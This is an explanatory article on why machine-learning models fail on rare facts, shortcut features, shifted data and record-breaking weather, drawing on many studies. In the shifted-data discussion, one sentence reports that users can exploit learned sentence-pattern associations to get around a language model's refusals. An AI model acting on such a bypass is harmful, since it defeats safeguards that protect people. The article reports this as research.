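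His explanation also shows why more data may not help. Suppose case A is 100 times as common as case B, and the two differ in one attribute. If 2% of attribute values are wrong, about two corrupted A's look like B for every real B. When A and B have different answers, the program learns the wrong answer for B. Ten times as much data would include ten times as many real B's and corrupted A's, so the ratio would stay the same. This noise is in the data, unlike the gradient noise that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe, so longer training doesn't average it away.

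### Facts that appear once

Gaps in a language model's training data can lead it to make false statements, often called hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used the Good–Turing estimate to derive a minimum for how often this happens.

Training text gives some people's birthdays many times, others once and others never. A model that predicts text well has to leave some probability for birthdays it hasn't seen, and the right amount is roughly the missing mass. But no pattern shows which of the unseen dates are correct, and only one of 365 dates is true for each person, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. By Good–Turing, the missing mass is about the share of training facts that appear exactly once, so the model's rate of false statements should be at least about that share. This holds even if the model has learned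 every once-seen birthday perfectly, because their number is used only to estimate how many birthdays are missing.

The argument requires the model to be calibrated, meaning its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

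$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears only once, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays $E$ is 364. If $s$ is 20% and calibration is perfect, the bound works out as follows:

| Training examples | Minimum error rate |
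| --- | --- |
| 100,000 | none (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to $s$, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for arbitrary facts in general.

$s$ is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose 20 people's birthdays appear once each and 80 people's appear 100 times each. A fifth of the people appear once, but they account for only 20 of the 8,020 mentions, so $s$ is 0.25%. The error rate in the bound is also weighted by mentions, so famous people count for more. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people will see far more errors than the bound suggests.

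The result doesn't make false statements inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could look up answers in a fixed database and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never state a falsehood, but it would predict ordinary text poorly. The bound applies to "base" models, which are trained only to predict text. Companies then train these models further, which could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training often fails to do so because most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score.

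Language models are known to invent references to books and articles, an error that Kalai and Vempala did not expect their bound to cover. Most books and articles appear many times in the training data, so the missing mass for references should be small. The two researchers suggest limited model capacity as one possible reason for the error. If so, the number of examples a model needs also depends on its size.

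### How accuracy rises with frequency

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reported some of the first large measurements of how a model's accuracy depends on the number of examples. For each general-knowledge question, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), rose from 25% to above 55%, or about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

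Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of these documents by hand, and only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Ten documents may therefore include only three or four useful ones. The researchers also found that questions about rare facts weren't harder for people, who did best on those questions when they had the relevant text in front of them.

To test whether having more documents causes better answers, the researchers picked questions across the full range of document counts, deleted all the documents they had counted for those questions, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that originally had many documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few.

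Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar curve for images. They studied 4,029 concepts across 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. Performance on a concept rose by roughly the same amount each time the concept became ten times as common in the training data. The pattern remained when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images.

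They then built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 image classifiers they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. But the gap was already narrowing in 2024. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

Frequency still matters in newer models. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports the same curve for image classifiers. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on an emotion correlated with how often the emotion's name appears in books.

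The widest recent comparison is by Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

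where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic. Starting from a quality of 0.50, a topic with ten times as many works would score 0.61, and a model with ten times as many parameters would score 0.81. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation.

The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion.

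Those two topics exaggerate the problem. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works (0.02, against a median of 0.55 for all the models), and its average score was 0.85. Asking for ten references on a topic with only 32 works is also an odd test, because there are so few right answers.

### Stored but hard to recall

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model failed to learn the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text that precedes the fact in the article and asked for the missing detail. To check recall, they asked questions without that text, in different wordings and in both directions, and required the model to get all of them right.

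GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. The next table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and the least-viewed fifth. "Thinking" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
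| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

So the model had stored most of the rarer facts, and the larger gap was in recall. This makes an older forecast look much too pessimistic. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters, about 600,000 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

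A fact on a Wikipedia page with few views isn't necessarily rare in the training data, because other websites copy Wikipedia and developers may include it more than once. We can therefore learn little from Calderon and colleagues' results about a fact that appears in a single obscure document.

### What the count leaves out

The number of examples a model needs depends partly on what it can learn from related things. Captions seldom mention yellow bananas, because people rarely state the obvious. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), models can still handle them because "yellow" and "banana" are each common and yellow looks much the same on any object. "Before an exam" is harder to learn this way, because it looks nothing like "before a game".

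Background knowledge can also substitute for repetition. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that adding surrounding knowledge to the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model improved its factual accuracy about as much as adding paraphrases. Conversely, a model that has seen little of a subject may learn little from new text about it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tested further training on updated facts and found that models barely learned the facts about rarely mentioned places, and never learned some of them.

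Retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant text and gives it to the model, removes much of the need for examples. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the right Wikipedia paragraph, models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people also do. An ordinary search program also helped most with rare facts, though it was somewhat worse at finding them than at finding common ones.

Looking up facts helps only if the reference collection covers the subject and the search finds the text. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that looks up facts to answer questions about pictures. It was right 74.3% of the time about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had over 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% of the time about those with under 100. In a sample of 1,200 failures, the subject was missing from the reference collection in 26%, and the search missed it in another 12%. Even when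 a model is given the text, it may use it better if the answer was common in its training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) found this in small models whose training data are public.

Reasoning can make examples of a particular case unnecessary. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two together. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Reasoning doesn't replace examples of arbitrary facts, however. In Calderon and colleagues' tests of models built for thinking, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those it hadn't stored.

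## Why do models fail on unusual versions of familiar things?

A model can have thousands of examples of a class and still fail on an unusual member of it, as Beery's models did with raccoons photographed by day. The model has usually learned a shortcut, a feature that often accompanies the class, which for the raccoons was darkness. Relying on a shortcut lowers the model's average loss, and it causes errors only on the few training photographs where the shortcut leads to the wrong label.

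### Waterbirds on land

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds that makes this easy to measure. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds (gulls, mallards and so on) are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. There are 4,795 training images, including 56 waterbirds on land, so the groups are roughly these sizes:

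| | On land | On water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds | 3,500 | 180 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,060 |

A program that used only the background to tell whether a bird is a waterbird would be right 95% of the time. About 23% of the birds are waterbirds, but the share is 85% on water and 1.6% on land. Using the background alone could lower a model's average cross-entropy loss from 0.54 to 0.17. The background is therefore real evidence, much like a base rate, but it should not outweigh the bird's appearance when the bird is clearly visible.

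Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3% (with each group weighted by its share of the training set), but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. If that group was the waterbirds on land, its errors added only about half a percentage point to the average error. The network had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning enough from them to recognise new ones reliably. Feldman, in arguing for memorisation, assumed that learning one member of a subgroup carries over to the rest, but here it carried over poorly.

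That network had gone through the training images 300 times. A network that went through them once already averaged 93.8% accuracy but got only 6.7% of the worst group right. A rule based on the background alone would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group, so the network had probably learned to use the background first.

The gap is wider in another of their tests, which uses photographs of celebrities. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training images, and a network trained to recognise hair colour was 94.8% accurate on average but only 41.1% accurate on its worst group.

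### Why the background keeps its influence

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that gradient descent can produce a classifier that relies on the background even when the real feature is easy to learn. A model with two adjustable numbers shows one way this can happen.

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. The bird's appearance $b$ always equals $y$, and the background $s$ equals $y$ in 95% of cases. The model computes a score $ub + vs$ and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. Its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-y(ub+vs)})$. The quantity $y(ub+vs)$, called the margin, is $m_1 = u+v$ on typical cases and $m_2 = u-v$ on exceptions. If $u$ and $v$ start at zero and the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the margins at the rates

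$$\frac{dm_1}{dt} = \frac{1.9}{1+e^{m_1}}, \qquad \frac{dm_2}{dt} = \frac{0.1}{1+e^{m_2}}.$$

The margin on exceptions therefore initially grows 19 times more slowly than the margin on typical cases. By the time $u \approx 2.54$ and $v \approx 1.46$, the model is 98% confident on typical cases but only 75% confident on exceptions.

Suppose reeds hide half of a waterbird on land, so $b$ is 0.5. The score is $0.5 \times 2.54 - 1.46 = -0.19$, and the model classifies the bird as a landbird. With a water background, it would have classified the bird correctly even if the reeds had hidden all of it.

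Training for 33 times as long reduces the problem, because $u$ rises to about 6. The model then fails on a waterbird on land only if less than a quarter of the usual evidence is visible. But $v$ stays near 1.5, so the background never completely loses its influence.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

Sagawa and colleagues knew which groups were in their data because they had made the groups themselves, but in medical data a subgroup can go unnoticed because nobody has labelled it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays.

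A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, and doctors usually treat it with a tube called a chest drain. When a radiologist reviewed an existing model's errors, he noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. He then labelled the test images and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases showed a drain.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a random image with a pneumothorax a higher score than a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one and 0.87 overall. The overall figure doesn't quite match the other two, because it would be their weighted average, 0.91, if both groups had been compared with the same negative images. Still, the model did much worse on cases without a drain. Errors on those cases are more dangerous, because patients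 with a drain are already being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

Besides rarity, a subgroup's difficulty can depend on how visible its features are and how accurately it is labeled. In a collection of bone X-rays, metal hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, but the AUC for those images was 0.98, against 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% of the abnormal images and had an AUC of 0.76. Joint disease is subtle and harder to see than metal, and the original labels had marked only 60% of the images with joint disease as abnormal.

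Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find subgroups automatically, by clustering images that the model represented similarly. This worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 84% of images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. It barely separated the subgroups on the bone X-rays.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners. The network's internal features may then not show which images share a problem. Checking accuracy by age, sex or other recorded attributes can also miss the problem, because the feature that matters may not be recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the same point about medical images in general.

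### Do larger models take the same shortcuts?

The chest drain still misleads much newer models. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well models pretrained on large image collections detect small pneumothoraces. For classification, it used "linear probing", which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its outputs. Most of the models did well when a drain was visible, but none did better than guessing without one. The models were bad at outlining the pneumothorax with or without a drain, so their good classification results probably came from recognising the drain.

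The effect can also be milder. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. Its confidence in a pneumothorax was higher when the image showed a drain, even if the patient had no pneumothorax. But confidence stayed below 0.25 for both groups without a pneumothorax, those with a drain and those without, while it reached 0.35 to 0.41 for images with a pneumothorax.

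General-purpose models take shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures, using 124 kinds of misleading association. The best model scored 37.1%. The researchers built the test from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, so this score doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. Training one model on artificial examples of such associations raised its accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement extended to kinds it had not trained on.

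In text, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate certain sentence patterns with certain topics. Accuracy falls when a familiar pattern appears in a different topic, and users can exploit the association to get around a model's refusals. The study did not cover models that reason before answering. Both tests are from 2025, so their numbers may be out of date for the best current models.

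Narrower systems still have the problem in 2026. In *SpurAudio* (2026), audio classifiers that learned a new class from one or five recordings were less accurate when the background noise matched a different class. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença report in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) that programs for finding objects in images often get much worse when the weather, sensor or scene changes. Many of these programs first propose where objects might be and then classify them, so improving the second stage can't help if the first misses a pedestrian.

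### Same score, different model

Chance partly determines which shortcuts a model learns. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They tested all 50 copies on the usual photographs and on harder ones.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
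| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies scored almost the same on the usual test, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images. Choosing the copy with the best usual score wouldn't have helped, since the researchers found no clear correlation between that score and accuracy on distorted images. All the copies did about equally badly on objects in unusual settings.

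D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with shortcuts that improve the usual score. For example, surgeons sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious moles. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the photograph, so the most accurate model for those photographs would use the ink. Every model would then have the same flaw, and the solution would be to change the data. When the process is underspecified, some models may already handle unusual cases well, and a test on those cases can identify them.

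The medical evidence for underspecification is mixed. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the usual test, a difference that chance would not easily explain ($p = 0.007$). The researchers also checked ten copies of a skin-disease model on four skin types and found unusual variation in only one ($p = 0.03$). Four checks would produce at least one result like that by luck about 11% of the time.

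### How much likelier can a mistake become?

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask when a model should work under distribution shift. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The correct rule fits the data, but so does a rule that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever that pixel is yellow. Both rules score the same on the usual test, but they disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel.

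Their first result covers shifts that only change how common each case is. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $P'$ the distribution in use. The weight ratio is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \inf_{E:\,P'(E)\ge\varepsilon} \frac{P(E)}{P'(E)},$$

where $E$ is any set of cases, such as the ones a model gets wrong, and "inf" means the lowest value the fraction can take or approach. In Waterbirds, birds on the "wrong" background make up 5% of each kind in training and 50% in the test set. They are ten times as common in the test set, so $\rho$ is 0.1 for any $\varepsilon$ up to 50%. A model with a 1% error rate on the training distribution could therefore have an error rate of up to 10% on the test set.

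To guarantee an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ in use, the model needs an error rate below $\rho\varepsilon$ on the training distribution. A sufficient number of training examples is

$$m \ge \frac{C\,d}{\varepsilon\rho}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon\rho},$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the set of possible rules is, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and $C$ is a constant. With $\rho = 0.1$, this is a little over ten times as many examples as without a shift.

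If a kind of case has zero probability in the training distribution but makes up at least $\varepsilon$ of the cases in use, then $\rho = 0$ and the formula gives an infinite number of required examples. The training data do not constrain the model's behavior on such cases.

The guarantee is also weak for rare cases that do occur in training, because it allows a model to fail on any set of cases with a probability below $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a model could satisfy the guarantee and still miss every patient with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000.

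To cover cases that training never includes, Aaronson and colleagues also assume sparsity, meaning that the right answer depends on at most $k$ of the $n$ input features and the learner considers only rules that use at most $k$. The two distributions then need to be similar only on the features used by the true rule or the learned one, and everything else can change completely. In the pixel example, the correct rule uses one feature (cat or dog) and the swapping rule uses two, so setting $k = 1$ excludes the swapping rule. The number of extra examples needed grows with $k\log n$, which is small because going from a thousand features to a million only doubles $\log n$.

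A sparse rule can still be a shortcut. If every waterbird in training had been on water, "on water" would be as simple a rule as "looks like a waterbird" and would fit the training data just as well. If a model learned the background rule, the theorem's guarantee would hold only where birds and backgrounds go together as they did in training. The theorem describes which changes are safe for a given rule, but it can't ensure that the model has learned the right rule.

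It is also unclear what counts as a feature, since a photograph consists of pixels and has no separate input for "bird". Aaronson and colleagues extend the result to rules that depend on a few combinations of inputs, but in the version they work out, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$.

An experiment with census data illustrates the idea. Simple models were trained on Californians to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then tested on other Californians and on Texans. The accuracies below give equal weight to the two income groups.

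| Features used | California | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 features look the same in California but are 9.5 points apart in Texas. Someone with only Californian data would have had little basis for choosing between them, except a general preference for simplicity. But a sparser model isn't always better, since eight features were too few and 449 did nearly as well as 102. The result comes from one task and one pair of states, and the researchers describe it as an association.

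### Does better ordinary accuracy carry over?

Although models with the same accuracy on familiar data can differ greatly elsewhere, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that this accuracy is often an excellent guide to accuracy on shifted data. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled the axes, the points often fell close to a straight line.

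Models that did best on ordinary test data also did best on data that differed from what they were trained on, though their accuracy was usually lower there. For small photographs of everyday objects, accuracy on the ordinary test set accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a new collection made in the same way. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Using more training data or training for longer changed both accuracies but not the relationship between them.

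Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The most dramatic was in spotting tumours in tissue images. Models that were right 95% of the time on images from familiar hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can be misleading. They trained 1,800 models on four chest X-ray collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar images and on the new ones was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the new images where the correlation was as low as possible. On a subset of 55,000,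 or 77% of the new images, it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar images tended to do worse on these.

A search like this is bound to favour a reversal, so the researchers chose the images using one set of models and measured the correlation on others. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The chosen images also differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. The reversal was smaller in other data sets. For drawings of everyday objects, the largest subset with a clear reversal was about 6% of the images.

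MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That figure doesn't show how much worse they were. Suppose one model is 2 points less accurate than another on 77% of patients and 30 points more accurate on the remaining 23%. Switching to it would raise overall accuracy by about 5 points, while most patients would lose only 2 points.

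The two findings are compatible. Suppose model A is right on 90% of all cases, while model B is right on 99% of typical cases and 50% of exceptions:

| | Exceptions are 5% of cases | Exceptions are 15% of cases | Exceptions alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 96.6% | 91.7% | 50% |

Model B has the higher average in both places, as Miller and colleagues would predict, but it is much worse on the exceptions. Its average falls below model A's only when exceptions make up more than about 18% of cases. So the straight line is useful for predicting average accuracy when the shift is modest, but it doesn't show that a model with a higher average is better for every subgroup.

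The usual straight-line relationship between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data can bend or reverse. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that misleading associations turn the line into a moon-shaped curve. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the two accuracies moved in opposite directions when the training data had many wrong labels and the models fitted them all. Stopping training before the models had fitted the wrong labels restored the usual pattern.

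Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that work with both images and text, without training them on the X-ray collections. On the selected X-rays, the correlation for these models was 0.94, with no reversal. The researchers warn that this isn't evidence of robustness, because the images may all have been new to these models, or may all have been in their training data.

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on a new population without labelling any of its cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods fail when subgroups involve strong misleading associations, though they work reasonably well otherwise. A hospital that wants to know how a model does on untreated pneumothorax therefore still needs a radiologist to find and label some cases.

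## Can a model forecast an event beyond anything it has seen?

The models were trained on a few examples of waterbirds on land and untreated pneumothoraces. Forecasting an event more extreme than anything in the training data is harder. Researchers have tested this most directly in weather forecasting, where archives cover decades and the weather keeps breaking records.

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations for how air, heat and moisture move, in small steps of time. A learned model uses a neural network instead. In the notation of Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, each step is

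$$\mathbf{x}(t+\Delta t) = \mathcal{NN}_\theta(\mathbf{x}(t)),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the state of the global atmosphere, $\Delta t$ is often 6 to 24 hours, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Training fits $\theta$ to about 40 years of past weather. For a longer forecast, the program feeds each output back in as the next input. The equations of physics hold on both sides of a historical record, but a fitted network comes with no such guarantee.

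Learned weather models are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with a physics-based model. They therefore still depend on physics-based models for training data, and usually for their starting conditions too, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out. But learned models now have better average scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, reports that the AI model GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

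### Training without major hurricanes

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained copies of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on different selections of the ERA5 data. One selection left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data in total. A control selection left out a random quarter of the data but kept those storms. The researchers then tested the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

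For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from copies trained on major storms had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. The copies trained without major storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken toward the strengths in that data.

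This did not show up in the usual scores. All the copies forecast global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the paths of the strongest storms about equally well.

The control makes this good evidence, because the missing storms are the only important difference between the two sets of copies. But the test is severe because it requires a jump from Category 2 to Category 5, and most new records beat the old ones by much less. The forecasts also went a little beyond the 988 hPa limit.

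Sun and colleagues also removed the major storms from just one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Those copies did much better on Category 5 storms in that ocean than copies trained without any major storms, though not as well as copies trained on everything. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure had stayed in the training data but didn't help. In a tropical cyclone, very low pressure comes with very strong wind, while storms at higher latitudes often combine low pressure with light wind.

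### Dubai's rain

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. In the ERA5 dataset, the 12-hour rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm, compared with a maximum of 33 mm there in the training period. The AI model GraphCast exceeded that maximum, forecasting 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, another AI model, got the timing right but stayed below 33 mm in its five-day forecast.

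GraphCast seems to have forecast an event beyond its training data, which FourCastNet couldn't do. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a model could do this. In *extrapolation*, the model learns from weaker storms in the same region and extends the pattern to a stronger one. In *translocation*, it learns from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere and applies what it learned to a new region.

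The researchers favour translocation as the explanation. The Dubai rain came from an extratropical cyclone, the ordinary type of storm outside the tropics, and the training data contained many such storms between 20° and 50° north with as much rain or more. The researchers also traced which parts of the globe influenced GraphCast's six-hour forecast for Dubai, and found an area stretching from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This second piece of evidence is weak because it shows where the forecast gets its inputs, not which training storms the model learned from. A proper test would retrain GraphCast without the similar storms, but that would have cost too much.

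They found no sign of extrapolation. GraphCast struggled even with the heaviest rain in the Northern Hemisphere, such as a storm over Florida in December 2023 that dropped 90 mm in 12 hours. Training on similar storms elsewhere isn't always enough either, because FuXi trained on the same years and still fell short.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can go beyond the events it was trained on. The paper describes a program called StormGen, which was trained without 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated storms well inside the excluded range. However, it received the opening rainfall of each withheld storm and a setting that called for an extreme one, so its task was easier than forecasting when an extreme storm will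 occur.

### A quarter of a million records

Results from individual storms can be misleading, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models on records over all land outside Antarctica. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind in a grid cell was more extreme than every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

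Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at nearly all forecast ranges, and the gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. They concluded that the AI models behave as if they had an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in training.

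### The forecaster's dilemma

A perfect forecast can produce the same pattern. These AI models give a single number for each place and time, and training them to minimise average error pushes that number toward the middle of the possible outcomes.

Suppose that, given everything known today, tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. There is a 16% chance of breaking the record, and the average temperature on days that do is about 41 °C. The best single forecast, 38 °C, is about 3 degrees too low on those days, even though it is right on average over all days. A forecaster who always said 41 °C would look excellent on record days but be 3 degrees too high on average overall. Judging forecasts only on days that turned out extreme therefore rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's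 dilemma.

The apparent error also grows with the margin:

| Days hotter than | Share of days | Average temperature on those days | Apparent error of the 38 °C forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 °C | 15.9% | 41.1 °C | −3.1 °C |
| 41 °C | 6.7% | 41.9 °C | −3.9 °C |
| 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | −4.7 °C |
| 43 °C | 0.6% | 43.6 °C | −5.6 °C |

This is almost a straight line, and no cap is involved. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general result. If $\mu$ is the ideal average forecast, $Z$ the outcome and $u$ the threshold, then

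$$\mu - \mathbb{E}[Z \mid Z > u] < 0,$$

and raising $u$ can only make the difference more negative or leave it unchanged. So growing underprediction is not evidence that a model can't extrapolate.

But the dilemma doesn't explain why HRES, a single run of a physics-based model, did better. If that run were a random draw from the same distribution, it would also average 38 °C on the days that broke the record, so it would look 3 degrees too low. Its own scatter would raise the root-mean-square error on those days from 3.2 to 3.8 degrees.

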